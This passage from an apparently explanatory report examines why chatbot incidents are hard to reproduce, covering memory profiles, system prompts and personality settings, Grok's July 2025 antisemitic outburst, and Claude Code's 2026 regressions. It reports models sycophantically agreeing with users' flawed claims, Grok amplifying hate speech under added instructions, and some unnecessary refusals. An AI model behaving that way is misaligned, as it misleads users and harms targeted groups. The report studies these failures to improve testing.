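The conversation did make a difference when it had revealed the person's politics. Participants also rated the model's guess at their political views from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if it made no guess. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with an explanation 0.20 points closer to the user's views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini. A very accurate guess therefore corresponded to an explanation about 0.4 and 0.25 points closer, respectively, than no guess. The accuracy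 of the model's guess at a user's personality was not significantly associated with agreement sycophancy.

These two results require different tests. An unrelated history may expose excessive agreement in some models, but a test for political mirroring needs a history from which the model can infer the user's politics. The participants also gave different ratings to 48% of the pairs of explanations. That figure is hard to interpret, because two explanations written without any context could also have proposed different policies.

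Jain and colleagues could not test the memory systems in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because the companies do not offer them through their APIs. They instead built profiles with a simple published method that extracts personality traits. A commercial profile might contain more about projects and dietary preferences and less about character, and its effect could be smaller or larger.

### A matching profile and someone else's history

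If memory makes a model more agreeable, the cause could be the facts about the user, personal talk of any kind, or just the extra length. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) varied these separately. The study gave 14 models 3,298 test messages under 13 conditions, using invented people from a public dataset. Each message contained a claim the model ought to question, written to suit one of these people.

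The study counted agreement as inappropriate only when the model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. The automated grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples and did about as well on another set of 99.

The researchers added a one-paragraph profile to the system prompt. It described either the person they had written the message for or someone else. They also added conversations of about 32,000 tokens. Some contained personal talk, and others contained only questions and answers about science, mathematics and coding. The table gives the average change from a test with no added context.

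| Added context | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile, directly before the message | +6.97 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| Technical conversation | −1.45 |
| Personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then the same person's conversation | +3.53 |

Length alone can't explain these results, since the technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The personal conversations increased it even when they came from a different person, while the short profile increased it only when it matched the person.

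This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which the models' understanding of a participant's personality made no significant difference, perhaps because the test messages differed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote theirs for particular people, so a matching profile was probably relevant to the claim, while the Reddit conflicts had no special connection with the students. This makes it harder to attribute Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45-point increase to the profile's content, and more likely that the instruction to use the profile caused much of it.

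The profile's effect also depended on its position. The same matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points when it came directly before the message, but by 3.87 points when a technical conversation came between them (2.42 with the profile minus −1.45 without it). With the person's own conversation in between, the profile added only 1.82 points, perhaps because the conversation already conveyed much of the same information. A tester who has the user's exact profile but puts it in the wrong place could therefore underestimate its effect by half or more.

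The rate of inappropriate agreement also depends on how the user writes. Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. This difference of about 20 points is much larger than the average effect of the profile. Rewriting an incident's message in neutral language, as a tester might do to protect the user's privacy, could therefore reduce inappropriate agreement more than leaving out the memory would.

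The study also examined whether training pushes models towards agreement. In three datasets of human preferences, people preferred the more validating reply, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than versions trained to favour the opposite values. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. A bare API evaluation can detect this kind of effect, because training changes the model itself.

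### Personal details where they don't belong

Memory can spoil a reply in several ways, including sycophancy. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for over-personalisation, the use of personal information where it does not help. Its 1,700 items are based on long conversation histories from 20 people. Of these, 418 test whether the model brings up the user's life when answering an unrelated question. For example, someone who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Another 400 test for sycophancy, and 882 test whether the model keeps giving similar answers to different questions.

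The researchers ran six models without memory and with four memory systems, which ranged from simple retrieval of past passages to tools that build a structured picture of the user. With memory, scores fell by between 26.2% and 61.1% in relative terms. For instance, GPT-4o mini scored 83.1 out of 100 without memory and 40.5 with a system called MemU, a drop of 42.6 points, or 51.3%.

The headline figures are less surprising than they look, because a model with no memory can hardly mention the user's hobbies at the wrong moment. GPT-4o mini scored 99.94 on the wholly unrelated questions without memory, so its score had almost no room to rise. The sycophancy questions are a fairer comparison, since a model can accept a false statement with or without memory. On questions containing factual errors related to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81.0 without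 memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.6 to between 55.8 and 62.0.

The memory systems ranked differently depending on the behaviour tested. Simple retrieval had the best overall score with GPT-4o mini because it was much less likely to include irrelevant details, but on factual errors it scored 38.6, about as badly as the others. So replacing an app's unknown memory system with simple retrieval might give a reasonable result for one kind of incident and a misleading one for another.

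Part of the problem was that the memory systems retrieved entries even when nothing in the user's history was relevant. The models then gave this text more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question, though attention, a numerical weighting inside the model, is only a rough guide to what caused a reply. Retrieving fewer irrelevant entries would not fully solve the problem, because some questions closely resembled the user's interests without being about them.

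Hu and colleagues also tried filtering or condensing the retrieved memories before passing them to the model. The most effective methods raised benchmark scores by up to 20.0%, but often made the model worse at recalling and using facts about the user, by as much as 8.5% on a separate test. A company that wants useful memory therefore has a reason to accept some over-personalisation.

The memory evaluations that OpenAI described in June 2026 focus on usefulness. They test whether ChatGPT carries facts into later chats, follows preferences and keeps its information up to date. In one kind of test, the model earns a reward for correctly using stored information about the user. These are sensible measures, but a memory system could improve on all of them while making the model more willing to endorse a bad plan.

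OP-Bench has its own limits. Language models wrote the questions, though people reviewed them. Each item is a single question, so the benchmark does not capture how memory affects a long exchange. It also covers only memory systems that developers can install themselves, and the companies' own systems may behave differently.

### Models that react little

GPT 5.1 is the main evidence that memory need not make a model more sycophantic. In the main analysis by Jain and colleagues, neither the participants' conversations nor their memory profiles had a significant effect on it. The null result for profiles is weaker than it looks, though. The published change of 2.8 points applies to participants who were neither men nor liberal, because the regression has separate terms for those groups. Adding the terms back in proportion to the 38 participants gives an average increase of about 6 points.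 The paper's alternative regression, which analyses all types of context together, gives 5.8 points with a standard error of 2.1. (The same adjustment changes Gemini's 45 points only to 42.)

GPT 5.1 became 8.8 points less sycophantic with long synthetic conversations, while its sycophancy stayed roughly the same with real ones of the same length. In the alternative regression, the gap between the two is almost 11 points. Something in the real conversations may have cancelled out a benefit GPT 5.1 otherwise gained from long input, although the two kinds of conversation also differed in topic and style.

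In the Meta study, the matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but the rate rose by 21.4 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. An increase of 0.3 points may still matter for a model that rarely fails. The lowest rate without personal context was 0.18%, and adding 0.3 points would more than double it.

It seems clear that newer models can be much less sensitive to memory than some of their predecessors, and that a large effect in one model is poor evidence about another. Testers should therefore measure the effect separately for each model by sending the same messages with and without memory and comparing the rates.

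A null result for one form of memory also may not hold for another. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with a profile but became 25 points more sycophantic with a participant's whole conversation, while Claude Sonnet 4 did roughly the reverse. All these experiments measured fairly common behaviour, and they had too few trials to show whether memory raises the rate of a dangerous reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

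### Why a past memory state is hard to recover

To reproduce an incident that involved memory, a tester needs the memory as it was at that moment. Write *M*ₜ for everything the app had stored about the user at time *t*, and *S* for the rule that selects from it. When the user sends a message *x*, the model receives *S*(*M*ₜ, *x*) along with the message. Afterwards, an update rule *U* combines the old memory with the latest chat, *C*ₜ:

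*M*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ, *C*ₜ)

The user can see part of *M*ₜ and sometimes part of what *S* selected. Only the company knows *S* and *U*, and both can change.

*M*ₜ is different for every user, and it starts to change as soon as the incident is over. With Claude's current version, something the user mentions in one chat is available in the next. ChatGPT's memory can change even if the user does nothing. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT has a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July, and after the trip it rewrites the memory to say that the user went there in July 2026. If someone received a harmful reply the night before such a trip, a test a month later would give the model a different account of their circumstances.

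Testing in the user's account can alter its memory. If an investigator sends the troubling message ten times in ordinary chats, later attempts may draw on earlier ones. The attempts would then not be independent, and the usual formula for the chance of missing a rare behaviour would not apply. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can start a temporary chat that uses their existing memories and custom instructions but does not create or update memories. This allows repeated trials without changing the account's memory, though the trials use the memory as it is now, not as it was at the time of the incident.

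Users also edit and delete memories, and the effects differ between products. In ChatGPT, a memory saved from a chat may remain after the user deletes the chat. In Gemini, users delete a chat to stop it from influencing later replies. Claude's older memory system removed deleted conversations from its summary, but the current one keeps memories after the conversation is deleted. An investigator might therefore find a memory with no chat to explain it, or a chat whose memory has disappeared.

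Records of these edits are patchy. ChatGPT keeps a version history for saved memories on some plans and platforms, which could be valuable evidence. Claude's data exports include memory, so a user who exports their data straight after an incident has a reasonable copy of *M*ₜ. But Anthropic does not log the changes that individual members of an organisation make to their memories, and nobody can undo a full reset. Turning memory off for an organisation, which the owner of a business account can do, immediately deletes every member's memories.

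A complete copy of *M*ₜ would still leave *S* unknown. ChatGPT's list of sources gives some indication of what it selected for a reply, and Google says that Gemini will try to explain which information it used from connected apps. Neither is a record of the text that reached the model. The companies announce new memory systems but do not publish their selection rules, so they could change how relevant a memory must be to be selected without users being able to tell. The same account could then receive a different answer to the same question, with no visible change in its memories or the model's name.

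Even an announced change can make old incidents unrecoverable. When Anthropic moved users to its new memory system, it let them export their old memories only until 9 September 2026. Someone who first reported a July incident in October would have been too late, unless they had already saved a copy. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complained that the move to a summary had been "really disruptive". They had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer", but the product no longer treated the list as fixed instructions.

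Rebuilding the memory by replaying the user's old chats in a new account is unlikely to work either. The app may summarise the same conversation differently each time, and it would use the current version of *U*. If the chats spanned six months, replaying them in an afternoon would also lose the dates that ChatGPT uses to keep its memories current. The rebuilt memory may be close enough to trigger the same behaviour, but if it doesn't, the tester can't tell whether the model has improved or the memory is missing the sentence that mattered.

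## Default system prompts, custom instructions and personality settings

An investigator who can't recover what a chatbot had stored in memory about a user may still be able to recover the user's custom instructions and personality setting and, for Claude, much of the default system prompt. These apply to every conversation, so a badly worded line can change replies on subjects its writer never thought about.

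### How the instructions combine

All three kinds of instruction reach the model as text in one long input. Companies train their models to give some instructions priority over others when they conflict. As far as outsiders can tell, no separate program resolves these conflicts.

OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive in an order it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers, who build products on the model, and then instructions from users. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, and most of the guidelines there are defaults that developers and users can override. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks models to obey developers and users except in certain categories of harmful request, where they should refuse or give a safer answer.

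The personality setting is hard to place in this order because the user chooses it but OpenAI writes its text. In ChatGPT, a saved memory can override it, so it evidently has less authority than a company rule.

Users may be able to override some lines of a system prompt but not others, as Anthropic's published prompts show. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic told Claude not to use emojis unless the user asked for them or had just used one. It also told Claude not to support self-destructive behaviour, including unhealthy approaches to eating, even if the user requested it. If a user's custom instructions ask for emojis and help with a starvation diet, Claude should use emojis but not help with the diet.

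Often the model can follow all of its instructions because they don't conflict. The same prompt included instructions for Claude to use a warm tone and to avoid confident recommendations about money. If the user with the savings plan had also set a custom instruction to be encouraging, a warm reply that laid out the facts and recommended nothing would follow every instruction. The model would not need the order of priority, and the user might still not learn that the plan was a bad one.

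Instructions about style have the widest reach because they apply to every subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the test report released with the model, describes refusals that had become long and elaborate. In tests about surveillance and political influence campaigns, some refusals revealed more than they needed to. Long replies also suited people in distress poorly. For the web app, Anthropic strengthened the prompt's language on keeping replies concise, which applied to all of these subjects at once. But a similar line in the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, lowered coding scores.

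The model may also copy an example from the system prompt. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 included a sample request for a birthday banner showing a fast blue hedgehog. The sample reply declined to draw Sonic, a copyrighted character, and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports typing in the same request and getting nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. Willison wondered whether the example would make the model slightly more likely to mention axolotls in other conversations. Nobody has published a test of that, but ChatGPT had already developed a similar habit of mentioning a different creature.

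### The goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures in metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer does no harm, and OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming.

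The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the creatures came up especially often for users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and enjoy the strangeness of the world. The part of the prompt that OpenAI published doesn't mention goblins.

Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all goblin mentions. If *R* is the average number of mentions per response across ChatGPT, the rates are:

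Nerdy responses: 0.667*R* / 0.025 ≈ 26.7*R*

All other responses: 0.333*R* / 0.975 ≈ 0.34*R*

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. A tester who matched ordinary use but left out the Nerdy setting would have measured about a third of the overall rate, while one who always turned it on would have measured nearly 27 times the overall rate. A tester would have needed one Nerdy response for every 39 others to estimate *R* correctly.

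The factor of 78 doesn't measure the effect of the Nerdy prompt alone. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more about fantasy games, for instance, and a single response can mention goblins several times. To find the cause, OpenAI had to compare responses to the same task.

OpenAI had used a reward signal in training to encourage the Nerdy style. It compared the signal's scores for responses with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal tended to favour responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". If the words had made no difference to the scores, the figure should have been around half.

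OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, goblin mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. If training doubles both rates, Nerdy responses still contain 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses, even though the other responses contain twice as many as before. Finding a behaviour mostly in one setting therefore doesn't show that the other settings are unaffected.

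The spread is possible because all the personalities use the same underlying model. A reward given in one setting changes weights that also produce replies in the others. Fine-tuning can then strengthen the habit, because developers often train a model on example responses, some of them written by earlier models. If those examples contain goblins, the new model learns to produce more of them, and its own responses may later be used as examples. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and a surprising number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

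This evidence makes the Nerdy reward a very likely cause, but something else in the training could have raised both rates. OpenAI hasn't reported the most direct test, which would be to train the same model with and without that reward.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins appeared less often in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. If former Nerdy users had then seen goblins at the same rate as everyone else, the overall rate would have fallen by about two thirds. But the rate rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting and had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

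By then, a test without the product's prompt could also overstate how often users saw a behavior. Employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so the company added an instruction to suppress them. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. A test of GPT-5.5 without the Codex prompt should therefore find more goblins than Codex users normally see, whereas a test of GPT-5.4 without the Nerdy prompt would have found fewer than ChatGPT users saw on average.

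The goblin mentions were also easy to investigate because OpenAI could count how often the word appeared. A tendency to validate bad decisions could spread from a friendly personality in the same way, but finding it would require a grader that recognises validation in many forms.

### Grok in July 2025

A much worse incident occurred on 8 July 2025, when Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that the underlying model was not the cause, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation at length.

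At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that ran before a post reached the model. The change unexpectedly added old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change.

The page *Groks instructies* reproduces the full statement, including the 11 instructions that the code had added. To find out which ones mattered, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments", and it blamed three:

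- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating the original post.

The first instruction is an obvious possible cause, but the other two could pass for ordinary style advice. An instruction to match the tone of the conversation would probably make Grok's replies friendlier in a thread about gardening, but it led Grok to add more hate speech to a thread already full of it. xAI said that the instructions made Grok prioritize engaging the user and following the thread over its core values, so it reinforced extremist views instead of refusing.

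To reproduce this incident, a tester would have needed both the added instructions and a suitable thread. The system might have replied normally to a neutral question even with all 11 instructions, and it might have refused to respond to an extremist thread without them. After deleting the instructions, xAI retested the system with simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the incident.

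xAI gave two reasons for saying that the model was not the cause. The fault lay in code outside the model, and no other service that used a Grok model was affected. If that is right, a developer who tested Grok through the API on 8 July would have found nothing unusual while the account on X was praising Hitler.

This is good evidence that the added text triggered the incident, but the model may have contributed too. A different model might have refused to join in with hate speech even with the same instructions. Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds at least partly like a description of the model. Outsiders also mostly have to trust xAI's account of which lines were responsible, because it didn't publish the number of trials in its ablations, the rate of bad replies with each line removed, or whether any of the three lines could cause the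 behaviour alone.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the explanation a flimsy excuse and attributed the controversy to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok. The replacement prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they had good empirical support. This is consistent with xAI's account of the 16 hours, since the old line didn't require evidence, but it suggests that the company removed the old wording and kept some of the aim behind it.

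xAI said that it normally tests a new model first by itself and then connected to the account on X, with its system prompt and tools. This is a sensible procedure for a new model, but the July fault came from a change to the surrounding code, and xAI mentions no test of that change before it went live.

Deleting the faulty instructions had fixed the original trigger, but by then the search tool could return news of the incident to the model. Willison (2025) quoted a later xAI explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompt again to address this.

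### The argument for leaving the system prompt out

Anthropic deliberately left the system prompt out of the wellbeing evaluations of its Claude 4.5 models. These evaluations covered suicide, self-harm and sycophancy, and included tests on real conversations. Anthropic said that omitting the prompt from the suicide and self-harm tests gave a clearer view of the model's "underlying tendencies".

One reason to test models without a system prompt is that it makes them easier to compare. Anthropic writes a different system prompt for each model, so when two models behave differently in the app, either the model or the prompt could be responsible. Sending both the same messages with no system prompt rules out the prompt as the cause. It also makes results more stable, since a company can edit a prompt at any time without changing the model's name.

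A bare test is also relevant to API developers, whom Anthropic encourages to add safeguards comparable to those in the app's prompt. But most serious products have a system prompt, so a bare score measures the model developers start with rather than the product their users get.

A test that omits the system prompt can still change. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced the model that plays the user in its long test conversations and the model that grades them. The new simulated users were more persuasive and the new grader was slightly stricter, and Anthropic warned that scores might differ from those it had published before.

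A test without a system prompt doesn't measure the app, and Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how much that can matter. Starting with the Opus 4.8 card in May, the company reported results both through the API without a system prompt and with the default prompt from claude.ai, its web app. It did the same for Sonnet 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September.

The table gives results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5. Each figure is the share of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, with the published margin of error in percentage points.

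| Model | API, no system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |

Adding the prompt moved Fable 5 from the lowest score to the highest and Sonnet 4.6 from the highest to the lowest. Someone who used the API scores to choose the safest app for a vulnerable user would have picked the wrong model.

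The prompt raised Fable 5's score by 38 points and Sonnet 4.6's by 8. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the 30-point difference between these gains has a margin of about 19 points, so it is probably real. But the two models' API scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance.

Each model had its own prompt, so these gains don't come from identical instructions. Anthropic also wrote some of the instructions in response to problems it had already seen. Without a prompt, Opus 4.8 tended to speculate about the causes of users' distress and present itself as always available. Before launch, Anthropic added instructions against both and found that the problems became less common. It also dealt with most of Fable 5's regressions on suicide and self-harm by updating the prompt. Testing without a prompt is a good way to find what the prompt needs to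 fix, but if Anthropic then measures the new prompt on similar conversations, the improvement may be larger than it would be with real users.

The card for Fable 5.1 shows why both results are useful. On single requests for harmful help, Anthropic found that the share of harmless replies through the API fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1. With the claude.ai prompt, the two models were almost identical, at 99.54% and 99.53%. The API test revealed a decline in the model that a test of the app would have missed, but on its own it would have suggested that the app had also become less safe, when it apparently hadn't.

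The difference looks larger as a failure rate. Fable 5.1 gave a harmful reply to 5.33% of these requests without the prompt and 0.47% with it, about one eleventh the rate. But the prompt also made it refuse 0.34% of the sensitive but acceptable questions, compared with none through the API. For this model, a test without the prompt would overestimate harmful replies and miss the unnecessary refusals.

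A default prompt can also make a model less safe. In simulated conversations about child safety, Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately 92% of the time through the API but only 85% with the claude.ai prompt. The May card reports a similar drop, from 95% to 84%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic has observed that the prompt sometimes makes its models more permissive towards fictional and creative framings, which might explain both drops.

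Even the claude.ai results don't fully reflect the app, because they use a nearly final version of the prompt and simulated users, and leave out the additional safeguards Anthropic runs in production. For example, when a conversation on claude.ai suggests a risk of suicide, a separate classifier can display a banner with details of crisis services. A grader who reads only the model's replies would give no credit for this banner. The comparison is best understood as an ablation of one layer, the default prompt, and it provides little evidence about how that prompt interacts with a particular user's memory and custom instructions.

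### What outsiders can learn from published prompts

An investigator needs to test with the system prompt that was in use at the time of the incident. Anthropic publishes dated versions of its core prompt, and Willison has turned them into a file history that highlights the changes. The history shows, for example, that Anthropic updated the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 January 2026, three months after the first version. If a user reported that Haiku had started behaving differently that week, an investigator could run the same messages through the API with the old and new prompts and compare how often the reported behaviour occurs.

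Outsiders can also compare the history with other documents. In tests without a system prompt, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a dangerous request about drugs and then supplied related practical details. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but described how to make the injection safer. The model's published system prompt contains a new paragraph that forbids specific advice on doses, timing and methods of taking illegal drugs, but allows warnings about overdoses and dangerous combinations. Anthropic says the prompt greatly reduces the problem. An outsider can therefore see the weakness and the likely remedy, and could remove that paragraph to measure its effect.

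Deleted lines can suggest new tests too. According to an AI-generated summary in Willison's collection, Fable 5's prompt had rules against thanking users for reaching out, inviting them to continue talking or repeating that Claude was willing to talk. Fable 5.1's prompt dropped these rules, which were meant to avoid encouraging dependence. Anthropic may have decided the new model no longer needed them, or may have wanted a shorter prompt. The change doesn't show that Fable 5.1 encourages dependence, but it is a good reason to test for it.

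Some published rules affect later turns in a conversation. Under Fable 5.1's prompt, once Claude has refused to reproduce song lyrics, it must keep refusing narrower or reworded requests until the conversation ends. A test of one of these later requests must therefore include the earlier refusal.

The versions for chats with web search are unpublished, and so is some other text. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations that no longer appeared in the published prompt. The model's reply included detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to a separate block of instructions. It also listed blocks for memory, past chats, web search and file creation, which depend on the features that are switched on. A model's description of its own input isn't fully reliable, so this list is only a rough guide to what a tester may be missing.

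Anthropic can add further instructions during a long conversation. Opus 4.7's prompt refers to a "long_conversation_reminder", which Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. The prompt lists five other reminders and warnings, some of which a classifier can trigger, but doesn't include their wording. A tester who pastes in the published prompt and a user's 80-message transcript could therefore be missing instructions that Anthropic added during the conversation.

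Publishing system prompts also helps people hold a company to its promises. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Outsiders who can't read those messages can only look for signs of bias in the replies, and any bias they find could equally come from training.

After the July incident, xAI said it would publish the new system prompt for Grok's account on X. This would let outsiders see the instructions xAI intended to use, but not necessarily everything the model received. On 8 July, code added the harmful instructions by mistake, so a tester using the intended prompt would have left them out.

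## Reasoning modes, model routing and context management

A tester could copy a user's system prompt, memory and custom instructions exactly and still get a different reply, because the app also controls how long the model thinks, which model handles the message and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. Any of these can change while the model's name stays the same. The best-documented case is Claude Code, a coding product that became noticeably worse in spring 2026 although the model behind it had not changed.

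### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In Claude Code, the model works on a software project by reading files, running commands and editing code. The program on the user's computer sends requests to the model through Anthropic's API, and each request sets the model's reasoning effort.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in internal tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent but much faster results on most tasks.

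A message in the product explained the change, but users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the higher default and called the March decision the wrong trade-off.

The second change was a bug. Claude Code normally resends the whole conversation with each request, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but discards it after a period of inactivity, so the first message after a long break is slow and expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* repeats an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a single message sent after an hour's break from a 900,000-token conversation could use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance.

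On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a programmer exchanged ten messages with Claude after a long lunch. By the tenth, the model should have had all its reasoning since lunch, but it received only the most recent block. Its earlier edits were still in the context, without the reasoning behind them.

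Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The altered requests also no longer matched the cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some people's allowances ran out unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change came on 16 April, alongside Opus 4.7, a model that tends to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction in place, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

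Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its size or say whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points. Anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it could have a different effect on its own.

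The three changes overlapped only in part:

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Repeated deletion of reasoning | Brevity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lowered | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Lowered | After an idle hour | No |
| 7–9 April | Restored | After an idle hour | No |
| 10–15 April | Restored | No | No |
| 16–19 April | Restored | No | Yes |

A complaint from 2 April could have had two causes, and anyone trying to reproduce it on 12 April would have found neither. A user who switched to Opus 4.7 on its first day would have had trouble distinguishing the new model's behavior from the effects of the new instruction.

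Some users had data as well as impressions. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that, over time, Claude had moved from researching before it edited to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in this analysis, but the symptoms are close to what one would expect from lower effort and missing reasoning.

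### Why the API was unaffected

All three changes altered what Claude Code sent to the model. Claude Code set the effort level in each request, deleted earlier reasoning through an API setting that kept only the latest block, and included the brevity instruction in its system prompt. Developers who called the API directly chose their own effort level and wrote their own prompts, so their results didn't change. A bare API evaluation on 2 April would have correctly found that Claude was the same model as before, but it would have missed the problem affecting Claude Code users.

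A tester could still have reproduced each of the three faults through the API by requesting medium effort, deleting the earlier reasoning on every turn, or pasting in the brevity instruction. Outsiders knew about the lower effort because Anthropic had announced it. They had no notice of the bug, and Anthropic itself needed over a week to find the cause.

The faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other programs on the same foundations as Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Some developers therefore saw the problem too, depending on which Anthropic software their programs used to reach the model.

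### Why Anthropic couldn't reproduce the complaints

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the reported problems.

The evaluations had worked reasonably well for the lower effort. They showed a slight loss of intelligence before the change, and Anthropic decided the extra speed was worth it. A small average loss can hide a large one on the hardest tasks, which may be the ones users remember. Anthropic hasn't published results showing whether this happened.

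The bug was much harder to catch because it appeared only after an idle hour. An automated test that runs through a task without pausing never triggers the bug, however often the test is repeated. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff, many of whom were using a version meant for trying out new features rather than the public one.

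Two unrelated changes then hid the bug from people looking for it. One was an experiment, run only inside Anthropic, with how its servers queued messages. Anthropic says this made the bug harder to reproduce but doesn't explain how. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Employees who tested the public version could therefore still see normal behaviour.

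Suppose 10% of sessions include an idle hour and the display change suppresses the bug in 80% of those. The bug then appears in 2% of sessions, and an employee who tries 20 ordinary sessions has a 67% chance of never seeing it. A programmer who leaves a session open over lunch every day, on a setup where nothing suppresses the bug, would see it daily, so the two could honestly give conflicting reports of the same product.

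The brevity instruction passed the first set of evaluations because they were too narrow, but small declines are hard to detect anyway. If the instruction lowers Claude's success rate on an evaluation from 70% to 67%, a comparison of 500 attempts with the instruction and 500 without has a standard error of about 2.9 points, almost as large as the drop. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces this error, but a small evaluation could still miss the decline.

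Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible, and it has promised that more of its staff will use the public version. It also tried its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. Given access to the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

### From worse code to harmful replies

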